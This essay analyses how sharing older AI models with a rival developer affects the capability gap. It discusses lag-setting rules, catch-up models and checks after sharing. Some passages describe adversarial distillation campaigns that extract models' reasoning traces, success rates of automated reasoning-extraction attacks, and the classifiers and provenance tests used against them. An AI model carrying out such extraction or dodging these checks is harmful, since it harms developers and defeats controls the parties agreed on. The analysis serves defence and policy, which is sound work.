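The same problem arises when the recipient uses the shared model as a research assistant. The teams whose results supply the estimates of g presumably used AI assistants themselves, so multiplying g by a research speed-up would count some of that help twice. The calculation should include a speed-up only to the extent that the shared model is a better assistant than the one those teams had.

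The agreement itself can also change B. A recipient that expects a good model on schedule might cut its own pre-training. Gradient Flow argues that Chinese developers already limit their models' capabilities by relying on distillation instead of investing in their own data pipelines. If B rose from 7 to 11 during two years of six-month handovers, the recipient's visible gap would stay at about six, and nobody would notice the change unless the leader stopped sharing. The recipient would then keep the last model it received but fall behind faster than it would have before the agreement.

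The recipient might instead put the chips it saves to other uses. CNAS observes that distillation already helps Chinese developers conserve their limited computing power, and a full set of weights could save a whole pre-training run. The recipient could use those chips to improve the shared model, which raises g, or to work on separate models, which lowers B, but it can't use the same chips for both.

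### One-off gains and lasting speed

Improving a shared model gives a one-off gain. With L = 6, a = 2 and g = 4, the gap falls to four months soon after each handover. The next handover doesn't reduce it to two months, because the recipient starts again from a model that is six months old. The new model also probably contains many of the methods that made the last improvement possible, so the next gain may be smaller.

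A research assistant could instead make the recipient permanently faster. Let v be the number of frontier months the recipient gains per calendar month. The leader gains one by definition, so the gap changes by 1 − v months each month. It shrinks by 0.25 months at v = 1.25 and grows by 0.2 months at v = 0.8.

The table starts with a six-month gap, an agreed lag of six months and a new handover every six months. The last column gives the gap just after each handover:

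| Month | v = 1.25 | v = 0.8, no further handovers | v = 0.8, with handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 12 | 3 | 8.4 | 6 |
| 24 | 0 | 10.8 | 6 |

The slow recipient falls 7.2 months behind before each new shared model brings it back to six. The fast one has a better model of its own by month six, so it uses the new shared model only as a teacher or assistant. Handovers therefore limit how far a slow recipient falls behind but do little to hold back a fast one.

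Developers' past rates of improvement give a rough estimate of v without help from an older shared model. On the trend lines that scaling01 fitted to Epoch's index, Zhipu gains 16.2 points a year and OpenAI 14.3, which gives a v of 1.13. Moonshot gains 13.8 and Anthropic 25, which gives 0.55, or 0.76 if Anthropic's trend leaves out the unreleased Mythos Preview. The estimate depends heavily on which company counts as the leader.

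### Why catching up slows down

The path for v = 1.25 assumes that the recipient keeps its speed as it approaches the leader. In most economists' models of catch-up, the follower slows down as the gap narrows.

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why farmers with more education adopted new techniques sooner. In the first of their two models, the technology in use today is the best that was available w years ago, and education shortens w. A recipient that only runs the AI models it receives is in this position, because it advances at the leader's pace and stays a fixed time behind. Nelson and Phelps were dissatisfied with this model because the delay doesn't depend on how much a follower could gain by adopting what it hasn't yet used.

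In their second model, the follower closes a fixed fraction of the distance each year:

rate of improvement = c × (T − A)

Here T is the best available technology, A is the technology in use, and c rises with education. If T grows by 5% a year and c is 10% a year, the gap settles where T is 50% above A, and A then also grows by 5% a year. If T stopped growing, the gap would shrink towards zero.

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds the follower's own research. In frontier months, its equation becomes

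v = r + d × gap

where r is the monthly gain from the recipient's own research, and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The gap stops changing when v equals 1, which happens at (1 − r)/d. With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, it settles at seven months, so these values fit a B of 7. The recipient then gets 70% of its progress from the leader.

That share is an assumption. In the paper's own calibration, the leader supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress and d is 10.6% a month. The calibration uses two judgments from an AI Futures Project scenario, that the follower starts six months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Nobody has measured r or d directly.

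Under this equation, a lasting speed-up produces only a one-off narrowing of the gap, because the closer the recipient gets, the less it has left to learn from the leader. The evidence on assistants suggested that a year-old model might make a strong laboratory 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast if it had no other assistant. If v stayed constant at 1.4, the recipient would close a seven-month gap in less than eighteen months. Under the equation, if the assistant makes only the recipient's own research 1.4 times as fast, r rises to 0.42 and the gap settles at 5.8 months. If it also speeds up learning from the leader by the same factor, the gap settles at 4.1 months.

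A weak recipient may not keep pace at all. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared the Nelson–Phelps equation with a version in which knowledge spreads more slowly to followers that are very far behind, perhaps because they can't yet use it. In the second version, a follower falls further behind forever if its own growth rate plus its catch-up rate is less than the leader's growth rate. This version fitted data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 better than the first. The estimates implied that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind the United States.

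The draft is labeled preliminary, and national productivity is a distant analogy for AI models. Still, the draft suggests that B may have no stable value for a recipient with few chips and engineers. Only the agreed lag would then keep the gap from growing, and the recipient would depend completely on the leader.

Benhabib and Spiegel also ask why a follower that gets technology free would pay for research. In a simple version of their model, the follower puts all its effort into imitation while it is far behind and switches entirely to its own research once it is close. A short agreed lag could therefore push a recipient into original research, while a long one would discourage it.

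### If the leader slows down

The formula measures progress in frontier months, so the unit changes when the leader's pace changes. Suppose the leader drops to half speed while the recipient is seven months behind, with r = 0.3 and d = 0.1. After a year, the capability gap has halved, from seven of the old frontier months to about 3.5. The calendar gap is still seven months, because the leader now takes two months to make the progress it used to make in one. If the leader stays at half speed, the calendar gap eventually settles at four months.

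If the leader stops completely, the recipient needs about 12 months to draw level. It closes most of the gap early by learning from the leader, but has to cover the rest with its own slow research. With an agreed lag of six months, the recipient would get the leader's last model halfway through that time, so sharing would halve how long the leader could pause before being caught. With a twelve-month lag, the model would arrive just as the recipient caught up anyway. Growing computing power also shortens these times. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that secretly resumes work a year into a joint pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, compared with 12 at the start.

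In one of the two US slowdowns ChinaTalk considers, American developers keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each model. If following closely is worth about six months to Chinese developers and American companies add six months to the wait, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects a release delay to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. *America First* similarly argues that developers who depend on the leader's public models won't necessarily take the lead when those models stop improving.

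The other way to narrow the gap is to limit the leader's computing or its use of AI in research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing used for the last one. At 3.25 months per doubling of computing, the rate implied by the Institute for Progress's figures, a leader that gave up half its chips would lose a little over three months.

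One objection is that Chinese developers might not need American models as much as ChinaTalk's argument assumes. They also have a backlog, since a developer seven months behind still has seven months of released models to learn from before a delay affects it. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers improved more from one model to the next in the skills where they lagged. But after accounting for the quality of a developer's previous model, it found no evidence that a stronger rival model predicted a stronger next one. This fits the idea that weak skills are easier to improve. If that is right, slowing the leader would do less to slow its followers. The study is observational and can't identify the cause, so it weakens ChinaTalk's argument without refuting it.

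Another objection is that Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both doubt that this gives them an advantage, because laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments.

A sharing agreement would partly undo a release delay. At present, copied abilities reach Chinese models perhaps six to eight months after an American developer first has them. Holding models back for another six months would lengthen that to 12 to 14 months. A model shared 12 months after its first internal use would then reach the recipient no later than copied abilities would. Shared models would therefore probably matter more if the leader delayed its releases.

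### What overtaking would take

A recipient that only improves shared models overtakes the leader when g exceeds L + a. With a twelve-month lag and four months of work, it would have to add more than 16 frontier months, far above any estimate. With a four-month lag and three months of work, it would have to add just over seven, which is within the range of estimates for programming. Even then, the recipient would need a method that the leader lacks, because the leader could apply the same method to a newer model.

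Staying ahead is harder still, because once the gap reaches zero, the recipient learns nothing more from the leader and its own research has to match the leader's pace. In the example above, r would have to rise from 0.3 to 1. Epoch AI similarly thinks that only a developer's own innovations give it a chance of overtaking. It expects leaders to benefit more as AI takes over research, because they can run more copies of the best models.

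The leader could instead lose its place by slowing down, but in the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the slowdown would have to be extreme. The leader normally spends half its computing on research and could cut that to about 1% without ever losing the lead. The figure is so low because the paper assumes that the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full pace and that quadrupling research computing only doubles the speed. A more independent follower would threaten the lead much more. If it were six months behind but had the leader's computing power and relied entirely on its own research, it would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months.

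Overtaking the leader temporarily might not matter much. In the same calibration, a follower that keeps working while the leader pauses for 36 months overtakes it, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after it restarts. The temporary lead would matter more if the follower could use it, for example in cyberattacks.

Extrapolations from test scores conflict on whether Chinese models are on course to overtake American ones. scaling01 found that, if current trends held, Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis index has a maximum score, which may hide some of the leader's progress.

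AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the gap will stay about the same size but describes one way it could close, which is for China to concentrate its computing in one project. The gap depends on how much computing a single project can use. Google, probably the largest American owner, has about 15% of the world's advanced computing and OpenAI has 5–10%, while DeepSeek has barely 1%. China as a whole has about 10% by the estimate given earlier, so a project with half of that would be at the low end of OpenAI's range. Sharing a model could make such a project easier to set up, because Chinese companies that all received the same strong model would have less reason to use chips on separate pre-training runs.

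## Terms of sharing that limit the gain, and checks afterwards

A leader that thinks an older model would help the recipient too much can share less of it or share it later. Sharing less limits some of the ways the recipient could gain, but it also gives the recipient less reason to sign an agreement.

| Term | What it narrows | What the recipient gives up | Does it still work once the recipient has the weights? |
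|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access instead of weights | Further training, and research the recipient wants to keep private | Independence from the leader | Does not apply |
| A model from before post-training | Immediate use, including as a teacher, grader or assistant | The leader's post-training | Yes |
| Reasoning traces withheld | Distillation | A way to check how the model reached an answer | No |
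| A smaller version | Every route, because the model is weaker | Some ability and knowledge, though it needs fewer chips | Yes |
| A ban on training with the output | Distillation and synthetic data | A way to save computing | Only as a promise |

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that providers' rate limits, monitoring and terms of service operate outside the model. They protect a hosted model because every request passes through the provider's machines. A recipient that runs the weights on its own chips sends the provider no requests, so the only limits left are the ones the leader set before the handover by choosing the model's size, stage of training and age.

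### What each restriction takes away

A Chinese laboratory would find it hard to buy replacements for withheld post-training, because China's industry for expert-written data and reinforcement-learning environments is relatively underdeveloped, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It would also lose the model as a grader. CNAS notes that judging whether a program has moved an entire codebase to another language with every feature intact takes a capable model, though checking a sum does not. The recipient could make up part of the loss by training the unfinished model on answers from the best finished model it can already use. The unfinished model might well reach that model's level, so the restriction mainly protects abilities that the recipient can't copy from anywhere else.

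Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers, so a leader could share one of those with little extra work. CAISI found that GPT-5.4 mini was similar in capability to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that V4 Pro was similar to GPT-5, which is about seven months older than GPT-5.4. Judging by that single comparison, sharing the small version instead of the full model reduces the capability shared about as much as waiting another seven months. A small model shared after five months would then be about as capable as a large one shared after twelve. It would also run on fewer chips, so a recipient short of chips might prefer it, but it would be a worse base for further training.

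In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in July, that specifically targeted reasoning traces. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI's internal study found that student models trained on the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries. They kept that advantage after further reinforcement learning, when they had more computing to run on. By contrast, in the maths experiments of Javaheri and colleagues, summaries were nearly as good as full traces, probably because the questions were easy. OpenAI has a commercial interest in treating its traces as valuable.

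A ban on training with the output is easy to write, but Anthropic's terms already contained one when three Chinese companies collected millions of its models' answers. A government that had signed an agreement would have more to lose by breaking it than a company using false accounts. The agreement would need to say exactly what it allows, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, counts distillation under a permissive licence as authorised. It would also have to bind other companies in the recipient's country, because CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, the others can freely distil them from that developer's models.

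### What restriction has achieved

The clearest results come from the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic also described the fall as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The two ranges are equivalent, which suggests that Anthropic counted only reasoning, and that collection of ordinary answers may have fallen less.

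The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic combined controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of what it checks.

The remaining data might still be useful. CNAS quotes an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the first 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. At that rate, the 180 million messages Anthropic later counted over five months would be 1.7 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and a 99% cut would leave 17 to 45 billion. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train R1. At 1,000 tokens per message, however, a 99% cut would leave only 1.8 billion.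 Newer models also need longer and harder examples than R1 did, so a 99% cut probably hurts, but a 90% cut may not.

The measures may cost Anthropic about 5 to 7% of its revenue, and the company says they may not stay effective, according to the Hindustan Times. Part of that revenue presumably came from the distillers. The measures also affect other customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some developers must either rework software that reuses Claude's encrypted reasoning or accept that Claude will lose access to that reasoning and may produce longer output. Anthropic applied the restriction first to new accounts, then to all accounts on its two newest models.

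OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In its internal tests, automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Research in 2026, including work by Libon and colleagues, found that some defences against distillation failed against more capable attackers.

A sharing agreement should make hosted controls easier to run. Anthropic has to find distillers among a very large number of ordinary customers, but the leader would know who the recipient was and could cap its use from the start.

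### Why a rival may refuse hosted access

A rival that fears being cut off has good reason to insist on the model's weights rather than hosted access. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, for national security reasons, and in 2025 it withdrew access from OpenAI, an American competitor.

A host can also weaken a service without ending it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective on requests about building frontier language models, such as setting up pre-training, without showing users when this happened (quoted by Willison). Fortune (2026) reports that there was a backlash and that Anthropic changed course, but still defended its restrictions as a way to protect the American edge in chips. Such a limit is valuable to a leader because it makes the model less useful as an AI research assistant without affecting ordinary uses. But after that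 episode a rival government would find it hard to trust any hosted model with its own AI research.

A third party could host the model instead. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service, which offers Claude among other models, promises not to share customers' requests or the models' answers with the developers. That privacy would suit the recipient, but it would keep the leader from seeing whether the recipient was training on the output. An American cloud company would still have to obey American orders to end the service. To protect the recipient, the two sides could deposit the weights with a neutral state, which would release them if the leader ended the service. The leader would then have to accept that a serious dispute could put the weights in its rival's hands.

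### Setting the lag

If the recipient insists on weights, the length of the lag is the leader's main remaining control. The simplest approach is to make it longer than the gap the leader wants. An improved shared model ends up L + a − g months behind, so if the leader wants a gap of T months and expects g to exceed a, it should set

L = T + g − a

Suppose the leader wants a nine-month gap and the recipient would be 13 months behind without sharing. If the leader expects the recipient to gain six frontier months from three months of work, the shared model should lag the frontier by 12 months, which gives a gap of 12 + 3 − 6 = 9 months.

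The accuracy of the chosen lag depends on the leader's guess about how much the recipient will gain. If the recipient gains eight frontier months instead of six, the gap is seven months rather than the intended nine. If it gains only three, it stays 12 months behind, and the leader has shared older models than it needed to. If the recipient would be only seven months behind without any sharing, no lag can produce a nine-month gap.

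The leader can instead begin with the lag equal to the gap it wants and correct it after each measurement of the recipient's best model:

new lag = old lag + T − measured gap

With the same recipient, the leader starts with a lag of nine months and measures a gap of six. That is three months too short, so it raises the next lag to 12 months and the gap returns to nine. The leader didn't have to estimate g or a, but for one round the gap was smaller than it wanted. It also can't take back the first model, so the correction only affects later ones.

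Measurements of the gap are often wrong by a month or two, and correcting by half the difference reduces the damage:

| Handover | Lag, full correction | Gap | Lag, half correction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 11.6 | 8.6 |

If the leader measures the gap as seven months when it is really nine, a full correction wrongly adds two months to the lag, and a half correction wrongly adds one.

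The rule fails when the recipient built its best model without using the shared ones. Suppose the recipient is seven months behind through its own work. The leader wants a nine-month gap, so it raises the lag on shared models from 9 months to 11, then 13, then 15, but the gap stays at seven. The recipient no longer gets anything useful from the agreement, and the leader gains nothing. An agreement with an adjustable lag therefore needs a maximum lag, or a way to tell whether the recipient's new model came from the shared one. An adjustable lag also rewards a recipient for hiding its best model, because a recipient that looks weaker receives newer models.

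### Checks after sharing

Regular testing of both sides' models is the most useful check. CAISI already tests Chinese models against American ones, partly on unpublished tasks, and the same method would work here. A shrinking gap is a warning, but it doesn't show how the recipient closed it. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on scientific and programming tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Copying would explain that pattern if scientific and programming skills are easier to extract, but so would Chinese developers choosing to focus their own work on commercially valuable skills.

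The strongest tests of whether one model descends from another compare their weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) removes the structure that training gives to all networks of the same type and compares what is left. On small networks, including GPT-2, the resulting score perfectly separated modified copies of a model from unrelated models, even when the copies had been trained further, had weights removed or had weights stored less precisely. It also correctly sorted ten public models based on LLaMA-2's design into three relatives and seven others. But the tester needs the suspect model's weights, and the two models must have compatible designs. The method also classes distilled models as independent, so it would miss a new model trained on the shared model's output.

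Other tests only require sending questions to the suspect model. *Stemma* (2026) reduces each answer to one of a fixed set of choices and checks whether two models make the same choices over the same ranges of inputs. It reports more consistent results than earlier methods, whose signals could shift with the wording of the prompt or with later training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the original model's training examples. Later examples leave stronger traces than earlier ones, so a derived model's behaviour should correlate with that order. This method would suit a leader that shares weights but keeps its training records.

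Testing a suspect model by questioning it works only if that model is the one answering. According to The Tribune, Anthropic found that some queries to Moonshot's Kimi models had gone to Claude instead. A tester who received those answers would have concluded that Kimi was closely related to Claude, even though the answers came from Claude itself. An agreement should therefore require the recipient to submit the model's weights for testing or let testers run the model themselves.

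Distillation is much harder to detect than copying of weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) tested whether models distilled by DeepSeek resemble their teacher's family. The method usually traced each student to the model it started from or to a close relative. But the students did not resemble DeepSeek-V3 significantly more than other Chinese laboratories' models did, as chance alone would produce a difference that large about 13% of the time. With only 13 models, the test could have missed a real effect.

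The leader could instead mark its output, so that a student model trained on it picks up a detectable pattern. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tests this on students with about three billion weights. The method suits hosted access, where the leader generates the text and can mark it, but a recipient with the weights generates unmarked text.

Some signs of copying are visible without a special test, but they prove little. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, a personal blog post by ignacyr (2026), reports that Kimi K3 called itself Claude 15% of the time. The habit may come from the open internet, and a developer can train it away. Moonshot replied that K3 came out only 37 days after Claude Fable 5, which it considered too little time to train such a model. The short gap may rule out copying from Fable 5, but not learning from earlier Claude models.

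The recipient's unreleased models are the hardest to check. Outsiders can examine a company's internal models, as METR did during 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but Anthropic had agreed to this, and a rival government might not. Even if it agreed, inspectors would have to trust that they had seen every model. If the leader wants a nine-month gap and suspects that the recipient uses its models for two months before anyone can test them, it should aim for a measured gap of eleven months.
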